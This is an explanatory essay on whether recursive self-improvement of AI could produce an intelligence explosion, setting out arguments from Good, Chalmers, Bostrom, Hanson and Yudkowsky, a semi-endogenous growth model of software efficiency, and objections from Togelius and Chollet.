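# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Is Plausible, and What Open-Ended AI Research Would Do to Its Course

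## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI at an ever-increasing pace. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in a 1965 paper. An explosion would require recursive self-improvement, which means that AI does part or all of the work of building its successors. Recursive self-improvement could also happen without an explosion, if AI did much of the work but each new system arrived no sooner, and improved no more, than the one before it.

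For decades, mostly futurists discussed the idea. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls a meeting at Asilomar in 2017 where academic AI researchers were still averse to such speculation. In October 2026 he was part of a working group that tried to list the conditions under which pursuing recursive self-improvement would make sense. AI companies now discuss it as a practical prospect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help, and says "We are not there yet".

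### A conversation from before ChatGPT

Julian Togelius and Kenneth Stanley discussed the subject in *#81 JULIAN TOGELIUS, Prof. KEN STANLEY* (2022), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Both come from evolutionary computation, a branch of AI in which programs vary candidate solutions, keep some of the variants and vary those again. Togelius works on AI for games. He directs the Game Innovation Lab at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering and co-founded the game-AI company modl.ai. Stanley invented NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks, and novelty search, which rewards a candidate for being different from earlier ones rather than for getting closer to a goal. According to Lila Sciences' *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*, he was a professor at the University of Central Florida, led core research at Uber AI Labs and then ran a team on open-endedness at OpenAI. He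 now does similar work at Lila, which builds automated laboratories.

The episode discusses the intelligence explosion for about four minutes, from 21:27 to 25:37. It turns to creativity and open-endedness at 32:12 and returns to them in later segments on preserving diversity, what makes a discovery interesting and what a population contributes to a search. The show's reading list includes an encyclopedia entry on Good, an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley's book with Joel Lehman.

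Machine Learning Street Talk recorded the conversation in March 2022 and released it on 20 November, ten days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of the participants had seen a coding agent do a day's work. Both men's writings are a better guide to their views than a short exchange from that date, but the episode discusses two related subjects in succession. If important discoveries come from searches with no fixed goal, then AI research may be such a search too, and an intelligence explosion driven by AI research could go only as fast as that kind of search allows.

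### Good's argument

On his blog, Togelius traces the idea back at least to Good and says his favourite analysis of the core argument is a chapter by the philosopher David Chalmers. Good's version of the argument is one paragraph long and has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
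3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit that condition, but flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* includes it when reprinting the passage. Good expected the machine by 2000, which was too early, but he was closer on its construction. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he guessed that it would use vast artificial neural circuitry.

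In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning that leads from the third step to the fourth. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people can design. People designed it, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds, and to each one after that. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

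That reasoning gives an order, but not the size of each gain or the time each step takes. A series can keep rising forever and still stay below a limit. If the first machine gains ten points on some scale, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the total never reaches twenty. Chalmers allows that going from human-level AI to something far beyond it could take decades. He also allows for what he calls defeaters, such as a war or a decision not to proceed, which would keep intelligent systems from using their capacities.

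He also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the designers get faster but not more intelligent. If AI designers need two years to double the speed of their own hardware, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point. Either explosion could happen without the other, but they would reinforce each other if they happened together.

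All of this assumes that one system can be more intelligent than another on a common scale. Chalmers states this assumption explicitly and grants that someone might reject it, and Togelius does reject it.

### How a language model is made, and what an agent is

Good wrote about machines in general. The machines now in question are language models and the agents built on them.

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. During pre-training, a program runs through an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with what actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In post-training, which comes afterwards, developers show the model examples of good answers, adjust it towards answers that people or other models rate highly, and give it problems with checkable solutions,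 such as in mathematics or programming, reinforcing whatever led to a correct result. The second International AI Safety Report found that gains increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. To make the next model better, a company can use more computing power and data for training, or it can find a better method, usually by trying many ideas in small experiments and scaling up the ones that work. The computing power used for these experiments is called research compute, and using it leaves less for the final training run and for serving users.

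A model by itself only returns text. An agent is a model inside a program that carries out the actions the model specifies, such as opening a file, running code or searching the web. The program returns the result to the model, which specifies the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished or fails. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, defines agency as the ability to complete multi-step tasks over long time horizons and counts it as a requirement for automating AI research. Anthropic says its staff have moved from pasting chatbots' snippets of code into their editors to using agents that write whole files, run them, and pass hours of work on to other agents.

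When AI "improves itself" today, the "self" is the whole research operation, not a single program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the work of improvement can be spread over agents, people, automated tests and data centres, provided that what one cycle produces adds to the capacity for the next.

### Four claims in one word

People who say "explosion" are usually making several claims at once. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the hypothesis as a chain: artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate, and they end up orders of magnitude beyond their makers. It helps to divide the start of the chain once more, which gives four claims:

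- AI systems can do AI research.
- The loop closes, so that no step has to wait for a person.
- Each round makes the next one faster, or makes its gain larger.
- This goes on until AI is far beyond human level.

People often present evidence for one of these as evidence for all of them. For example, the fact that AI wrote a piece of code is relevant to research ability, but we can infer little about the rest from it.

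Closing the loop is hard to define. Conitzer's working group found that its members meant different things by recursive self-improvement. It could mean that AI speeds up the process as a whole while people are still needed for some steps, which he writes already seems true today. It could also mean that AI does everything except buy the hardware and approve the next step. In that case, he worries that people would keep approving work they no longer understood. Forecasts tend to concern the strictest sense. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent.

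Even full automation doesn't guarantee that the loop has closed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a workflow can run with hardly any human involvement and still feed little back, because its products fail evaluation or never make it into the next system. Conitzer provides a small example, though he ran the experiment for another purpose. Using an ordinary account, he asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so from a single prompt without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried a range of them with some success. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, so it could not take over the next round of the work.

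Anthropic's experience illustrates the difference between doing AI research and accelerating it. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of that code became a new bottleneck. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Hypothetically, suppose a new model takes ten months, eight for coding and experiments and two for human review. If agents do the coding and experiments eight times as fast, that part takes one month and the model takes three. If agents did it instantly, the model would still take two. The generation time, meaning the time needed to get from one AI system to its improved successor, can therefore fall by a factor of five at most, however fast the coding and experiments become. As long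 as each model improves on its predecessor by the same amount, progress becomes much faster once and then continues at a steady pace, so there is no intelligence explosion even though AI does most of the research.

The example would turn out differently if AI also took over the reviewing, or if better research made each step up larger than the last. Whether something like this happens in practice is an empirical question. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading toward a future in which people keep choosing directions and judging results while efficiency gains compound. Progress would then accelerate, at least for a time, before the loop had closed.

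The last claim, about distance, can fail even if the first three hold for a while. Conitzer says the process might fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI of the same general kind. AI could also get far beyond human level without an explosion, by gradually surpassing people in one capability after another, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes. Some definitions therefore put a number on the speed. She cites a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about a feedback loop where AI automates most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster within less than five years. Of those who answered, 53 per cent thought this at least as likely as not. A respondent could expect that much acceleration while doubting that AI would end up incomprehensibly clever.

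### Two meanings of "open-ended AI research"

The phrase can describe what researchers study or how they work.

Open-endedness research studies programs that search without a fixed final goal, keep what is new and interesting, and build on it. In Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Stanley defines an open-ended search as one that branches out through a space of possibilities and never stops producing interesting discoveries, ideally more interesting ones the longer it runs. His best example is biological evolution, which produced birds, mushrooms and bacteria without having a target such as flight. Most machine learning instead works towards an objective, a target not yet reached that is used to measure the search's progress. Practitioners call this hill-climbing, and its known weakness is that a climber who only goes up can end on a low peak.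 An open-ended search has no objective to measure progress against, so a person or program has to judge the interestingness of each find and decide whether to keep it.

Open-ended AI research here means research on AI, by people or machines, that follows what looks promising and has no fixed goal. Lila's article gives an example from another field. Thomas Sheppard, now on Stanley's team, once interned at a company that made synthetic diamonds, where substandard batches were supposed to be thrown away. One batch was odd enough that he kept analysing it, and those samples turned out to be the ones the company needed. Such a find is a stepping stone, a discovery that makes a later one possible, often in a way nobody foresaw. If advances in AI depend heavily on stepping stones, then AI research is open-ended in this sense, whether or not the researchers know about novelty search.

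Open-ended research and work on open-ended programs can occur separately. A team can study open-ended programs while working to strict quarterly targets, and a field can explore without fixed goals for decades without using an open-ended program. The two can also occur together. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) says that open-endedness could be both a force for discovering intelligence and a component of AI itself. Jeff Clune, a longtime collaborator of Stanley's, has since co-founded the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, which applies open-ended methods to self-improving AI.

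AI companies also use "open-ended" in a much weaker sense. Anthropic calls a task open-ended when it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. It also uses the word for a project in which Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents had an objective throughout, and their success isn't evidence for or against searching without one.

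### Four positions

Those who expect acceleration, from Good onwards, hold that once AI can do AI research, better AI means more and better research, which brings the next improvement sooner. Togelius doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Smith's interview with him, *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*, contrasts models' rapid progress at coding, a "well-behaved game", with their poor play in video games. Stanley argues that great discoveries cannot be reached by aiming at them. If he is right, a system built to climb towards higher intelligence would miss the stepping stones it needs. Clune and others who work on open-ended algorithms take much the same view of discovery and draw a hopeful conclusion, that open-ended search is the way to get AI that improves itself.

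## The case that self-improving AI would accelerate

Good's argument leaves open how much each machine improves on the last and how long each step takes. People who expect acceleration have tried to answer these questions, at first with philosophical premises and historical comparisons, and more recently with a model from growth economics.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers sorts machines into three grades. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

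1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise is conditional on no defeater intervening. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept all three premises without expecting anything very sudden.

In support of the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should manage it much faster. The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produced AI is "extendible", meaning easy to improve. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has the same drawback, because past a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible,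 since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so this step looks safer now than it did in 2010.

The last premise, which leads to the explosion, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows without limit, but if the gains halve with each generation, the thesis fails and intelligence levels off. The thesis would also fail if intelligence had a ceiling not far above ours, or if more intelligent systems weren't better designers.

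Chalmers does not prove this thesis, and he says that denying it may be the most promising way to resist his argument. But his argument needs it to hold for only one kind of system, and only for enough steps, perhaps a hundred, to reach superintelligence. Two years later he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who had commented on his paper had focused on the thesis. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose version came four years after Chalmers's, overcomes the case for scepticism.

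Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is a single thing. It starts with a capacity, G, that amplifies itself, so that a system with more G can build systems with still more. Programming ability might be one such capacity. H is a capacity people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. If a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, then H explodes along with G. This version needs no common scale for minds, but it requires showing, case by case, that G and H are linked in this way. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

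### Engelbart's team and the human brain

People have long used tools to make better tools, so history is some evidence about whether such a loop can run away. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about what that evidence shows. The book collects blog posts from late 2008 in which they debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom".

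Hanson imagines an investor studying the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has chosen a set of tools that can help improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in a closed loop, selling very little until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson grants that tools sometimes improve one another in rapid bursts, but these usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

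Hanson says Douglas Engelbart's team came closest to being a real UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century and understood in detail what people would do with it. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have made much difference. On his account, a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use it.

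Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked recursivity and a strong cumulative advantage. Recursivity is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure, and cumulative advantage means that each success makes the next more likely. He thinks these explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's project didn't. A mouse helps a programmer but doesn't change the programmer's brain, while an AI that discovers a better learning algorithm can use it to make a better researcher. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

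Neither man had many cases to argue from. Hanson's objection is stronger against the claim that a small group could race ahead of everyone else than against the claim that a whole field could speed up together, since the three bursts he cites sped up the world economy. He adds that farming and industry left a smaller gap between winners and losers than earlier transitions had, mainly because information leaked more. But if he is right about small insights, a self-improving AI would need a substitute for the large community that Engelbart lacked.

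### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom turned the argument into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The notes of an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 6*, give it as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a slow takeoff if it takes decades or centuries, a moderate one if it takes months or years, and a fast one if it takes minutes to days.

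At the point he calls the crossover, the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, so its own intelligence adds to the effort at the top of the ratio. Suppose that effort rises in proportion to intelligence from then on. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, intelligence grows by the same amount every year. For each doubling to take less time than the last, recalcitrance has to fall, or effort has to rise more than in proportion to intelligence.

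Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance might be low around human level. For example, a machine that could read very quickly and with human understanding would learn a lot from the internet, and its owners could buy it more hardware. Participants in the group's discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would already have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Pre-training has supported this objection for reading. One participant concluded that the case for a fast takeoff had to rest on a huge rise in optimisation power, and that Bostrom's chapter was too vague about its size. The size matters because the effort going into all sorts of projects increases all the time without any of them rivalling the rest of the world.

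*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast human and AI research effort are growing. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. AI research effort depends on how many copies of a model companies can run and how capable each copy is. In early 2025, the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, so the number of possible AI workers was growing about 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does very little of the world's research, but if it continued until AI contributed as much as people do, the total would grow about thirteenfold in the following year.

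That would be a very large rise in optimisation power. It extrapolates trends that human engineers and spending on chips have produced, and it assumes no feedback. Research could become much faster this way and then stay at its new rate of growth. The growth rate could keep rising only if discoveries by AI drove it.

### An explosion on fixed hardware

Early arguments for an explosion often relied on chips continuing to get faster. In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, though Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing both the date and the reasoning from hardware trends. Chalmers thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware. Sceptics doubt that AI could design and manufacture new chips fast enough to sustain an explosion.

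Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, supposes that AI can do every task in AI research and development, and that the amount of computing hardware stays the same from then on. Further improvement can then come only from software, which covers the architecture of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, fine-tuning, and the program around a model that makes it an agent.

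The argument starts with how many AI researchers could run at once. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the hardware used for training can afterwards run many copies. By Forethought's estimate, hardware that could train a frontier model in 2025 could run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and within a few years the number would be many millions. The first systems able to do all of the research might be slow. If they needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then reduce the computing power each copy needs. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months with human researchers, and guesses that automation would shorten this to a month or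 two.

This may also answer Hanson, because the large community would be inside the data centre. Millions of copies could make thousands of small improvements, as long as they didn't all have the same ideas.

Whether progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows down even though the number of AIs keeps growing. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number rises by half each time after that. Two AIs finish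 in a month and a half, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published an equation for this kind of problem in 1995, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how recent work adapts it to AI. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much research labour AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let L be the total amount of research labour. Then

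dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some researchers do the same work or get in each other's way, which makes λ smaller. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent.

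The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in percentage growth, which we get by dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. Like Bostrom's ratio, the fraction divides effort by difficulty.

Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. In Jones's economy, growth would die away if the number of researchers stayed the same. He suggested that better technology had also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers and so kept technology improving. That loop takes generations. Automated research has a much shorter one, because AI labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency:

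L = C · A

If a discovery doubles A, the same chips can do twice as much research labour. Putting C · A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

In a software-only explosion, C is constant. Doubling efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

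The returns ratio, r, is the number of doublings of software efficiency (A) that a doubling of research labour (L) brings. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so one doubling of labour can sustain λ/β doublings of efficiency. When AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency supplies one doubling of labour. If r is 1.2, that is enough labour for another 1.2 doublings at the old pace, so growth speeds up.

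Forethought and the figures below use r for the returns ratio, λ/β, but some papers use it for something else. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the exponent 1+λ−β. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values can differ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.6 and the returns ratio is 2.5.

### Three cases

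Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so fairly similar values of λ and β give very different results.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Infinite in the model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 34% shorter | 17 months | 18 months |
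| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 8.3 years | never |

The tenth doubling takes about four days if r is 2.5, but if r is 1.2, an observer might not notice an explosion for years. At 1.2, the second doubling arrives only 12 days sooner than it would at a steady pace, and measurements of software efficiency are far too rough to detect that difference. Ten doublings take 3.7 years, compared with five at a steady pace.

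The returns ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but λ also affects how sharply. If r were 1.2 with no duplicated effort (λ at 1 and β at 0.83), each doubling would take 11 per cent less time than the one before, and the model would blow up after 4.6 years instead of 7.5. These times are all proportional to the length of the first doubling. If automation had already cut that to one month, the 7.5 years would become 15 months.

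For the same reason, slowing growth can still be fast. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and software first doubles in one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. An r below 1 therefore rules out a software-only explosion but not a very disruptive year. Forethought's best guess for r on fixed hardware is roughly 0.5 to 2, which includes values above and below 1. Under its assumptions, Forethought calls an explosion "at least decently likely".

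*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls growth singular if it would pass every finite level before a fixed date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would stop the process first, but the model could still describe a long stretch of it well. Whether there is a fixed date at all depends on the form of the equation. If A grew at a rate proportional to A · log A, growth would keep speeding up forever without reaching infinity on any date. The model also treats labour as the only input that varies and assumes that every gain takes effect immediately, so it leaves out any shortage of research compute and the generation time.

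There must be some limit to what software can do on fixed hardware, and Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches it, reaching zero at the limit. It gives two reasons to think the limit is far above the first fully automated researchers. First, humans are presumably not the most intelligent creatures possible, only the first on Earth to be intelligent enough for science. Second, training the first automated researchers would probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These are good reasons to expect plenty of room for improvement, but they are weaker evidence about whether r would stay above 1 while AI used up that room.

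### More labour or more intelligence

In the equation, a rise in A lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or run them faster, but it doesn't make the researchers more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result "a labour explosion" and says that an actual intelligence explosion remains to be modelled. It regards the equation as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would be more productive.

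The lower bound is only useful for problems that more labour can solve. A million competent researchers might all be unable to have a certain idea. According to the same paper, even unlimited computing power would probably not let current systems succeed at problems whose answers can't be cleanly scored, since much of the recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable solutions.

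Forethought tries to include better thinking by counting an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. This requires estimating how many more researchers would be equivalent to having better ones, and Forethought has only a rough guess at how much capability gains add to r. In terms of Chalmers's version without intelligence, efficiency is a G that amplifies itself faster and faster when r is above 1. The ability to find a new approach to AI would be an H, and the equation doesn't include how much H a given amount of G would produce.

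## The case that intelligence is not a single quantity to be raised

Good and Chalmers wrote about machines more intelligent than their predecessors, and Bostrom wrote an equation for the growth of intelligence. Togelius doubts that intelligence is something that can grow in this way. François Chollet, who later devised the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by a different argument, and Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line.

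### Togelius's objection

Togelius argues in his book *Artificial General Intelligence* (MIT Press, 2024) that nobody can define AGI. *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025) considers several definitions. A system that could solve every possible problem would contradict a theorem. Defining AGI as a system that is good at the kinds of thinking people are good at requires deciding whether tying shoelaces or making a carbonara counts. The definition he finds most defensible is a system that does about 90 per cent of economically important non-physical tasks as well and as cheaply as an average professional. But technology keeps changing which tasks are important. Copying manuscripts, for example, was once skilled intellectual work done by monks. He says that on this definition we have already reached AGI several times.

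Others think the term is usable and already applies. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a fourth colleague argued in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards" today's systems are generally intelligent, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports. They could agree with Togelius about everything these systems can do and still disagree about whether to use the term.

Togelius's doubts that intelligence is a single quantity matter more for an intelligence explosion. Psychologists have a number they call general intelligence. They give people many tests, find that those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and use a statistical method called factor analysis to extract a single score. Togelius accepts that these scores correlate with grades and earnings. But different tests would give a different score, and abilities that correlate in people need not correlate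 in other animals or machines. Some crows seem to remember locations better than we do, chimpanzees beat us at certain short-term memory tasks, and computers have been better at arithmetic for decades.

In a 2023 blog post, Togelius compares intelligence with mass, colour, speed and funniness. If it is like mass, it has no upper limit and we can compare any two objects. If it is like colour, it has several components, each with a maximum. If it is like speed in a particular direction, getting better at some problems makes a system worse at others, just as going north rules out going south. If it is like funniness, people can roughly agree that one joke is funnier than another, but that doesn't mean there could be a joke ten times as funny as the best one. Togelius admits he is confused about which comparison is right, but he objects that people who expect an explosion assume something like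 mass and give no evidence for it.

The same problem affects claims of acceleration. A ranking gives the order of two systems but not the distance between them, so if intelligence can only be ranked, it is meaningless to say that each machine improved on the last by more than before. Whether growth accelerates also depends on the scale. If software efficiency doubles every six months, efficiency grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows at a steady rate. A claim of acceleration therefore needs a unit. Bostrom's ratio and the proportionality thesis don't have one. The growth model does, because it measures how much research labour a given amount of computing power can supply.

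Togelius more or less asked for such a model. In another post from 2023, he proposes banning the word "intelligence" from these arguments, so that anyone predicting a runaway has to say which systems can improve themselves, how, and by how much. He grants that training a language model on its own output would be self-improvement of a kind, but says it is very unclear how far this would go. The growth model gives estimates of how much improvement to expect, in the terms he wanted, though they depend on uncertain numbers.

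Togelius has never held that AI must stay narrow. In July 2022, a few months after recording the conversation with Stanley, he said he was aiming for "considerably more general" AI, though not truly general AI, which he doesn't think could exist. His disbelief in an explosion also doesn't rest on a belief that machines can't do science. In December 2025 he stood up at a panel during NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and told the speakers that their plan to replace human scientists was evil. *Please, don't automate science!* (Togelius, 2025) separates "weak" automation, which keeps people in important roles, from "strong" automation, which makes them redundant. He says that cutting people out might speed up science but would not be worth it. When others told him that full automation was not on the horizon, he replied that he hoped they were right.

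### No solver is best at everything

Chollet published his essay on 27 November 2017 and now lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, although the version people argued about had "impossibility" in the title. Yudkowsky responded for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which Togelius also uses. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems. For example, there are 2,048 possible sequences of eleven coin flips. Whatever the first ten flips were, one sequence continues with heads and one with tails, so any rule for predicting the eleventh flip is right for exactly half of the sequences, however good it is at noticing patterns.

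Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because the real world doesn't produce all sequences equally often. He compares several ways of predicting a coin. One always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is perfect for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so four heads and no tails give 5/6. With a 73 per cent coin, the rule gets close to the right answer within a couple of hundred flips, and it would also have learned 7 per cent if that had been the bias. A person can notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, which Laplace's rule can't. Each of these predictors handles more of the patterns that occur in the real world than the one before, and on a fair coin the more general ones lose very little.

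The theorem is therefore not an objection to an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires only that machines keep getting better at problems in our world, not that any machine be the best at every conceivable problem.

A more modest objection, which doesn't use the theorem, is that perhaps a mind can only get better at some things by getting worse at others. Chollet says every intelligence we know is specialised, an octopus's for being an octopus and a human's for being human. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* defends a similar view and lists related objections by the writer Kevin Kelly, among them that human minds are not general-purpose and that AI minds won't be either. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* responds that trade-offs in human thinking come from being a biological organism. A brain has to fit inside a skull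 and run on a body's food supply, while a company can spend money on more computing power to give its model another skill without making it worse at something else. Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet is that people have walked on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it.

### Situations, tools and bottlenecks

Chollet next argues that intelligence depends on the body and surroundings it develops in. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, he says, and children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He infers that mind, senses and surroundings have to develop together, and that improving a brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up only a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase its output.

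Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that any learner needs some experience, but points out that this doesn't establish how much. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, started in 2017 with no record of human games and became far better at Go than any person after playing against itself for three days. Perhaps an AI could learn to use an octopus's body in three days too. This is a reasonable reply, but a practice game of Go takes very little computation and ends with a clear winner, while experience in AI research comes from experiments that can tie up thousands of chips. The Go example therefore doesn't show that an AI could get enough research experience with little computation.

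Chollet also observes that people with extraordinarily high IQs don't take over the world and don't usually solve its great problems. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between them reveal little about what other designs could do. Otherwise, we could infer from what the cleverest chimpanzee can do that nobody would ever build a rocket. His answer rebuts the use of human intelligence as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how high the limit is.

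Chollet's argument from culture is that most human ability lies outside our heads, in books, mathematics, computers and other people. He says no individual could build an AI alone, though billions of people over thousands of years may eventually do it together. He concludes that a single superhuman AI could not build something greater than itself either. Yudkowsky replies that this depends on a plainly false premise, that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. His counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed everything people had learned about Go. He adds that people don't combine their abilities very efficiently, citing Garry Kasparov's win against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online.

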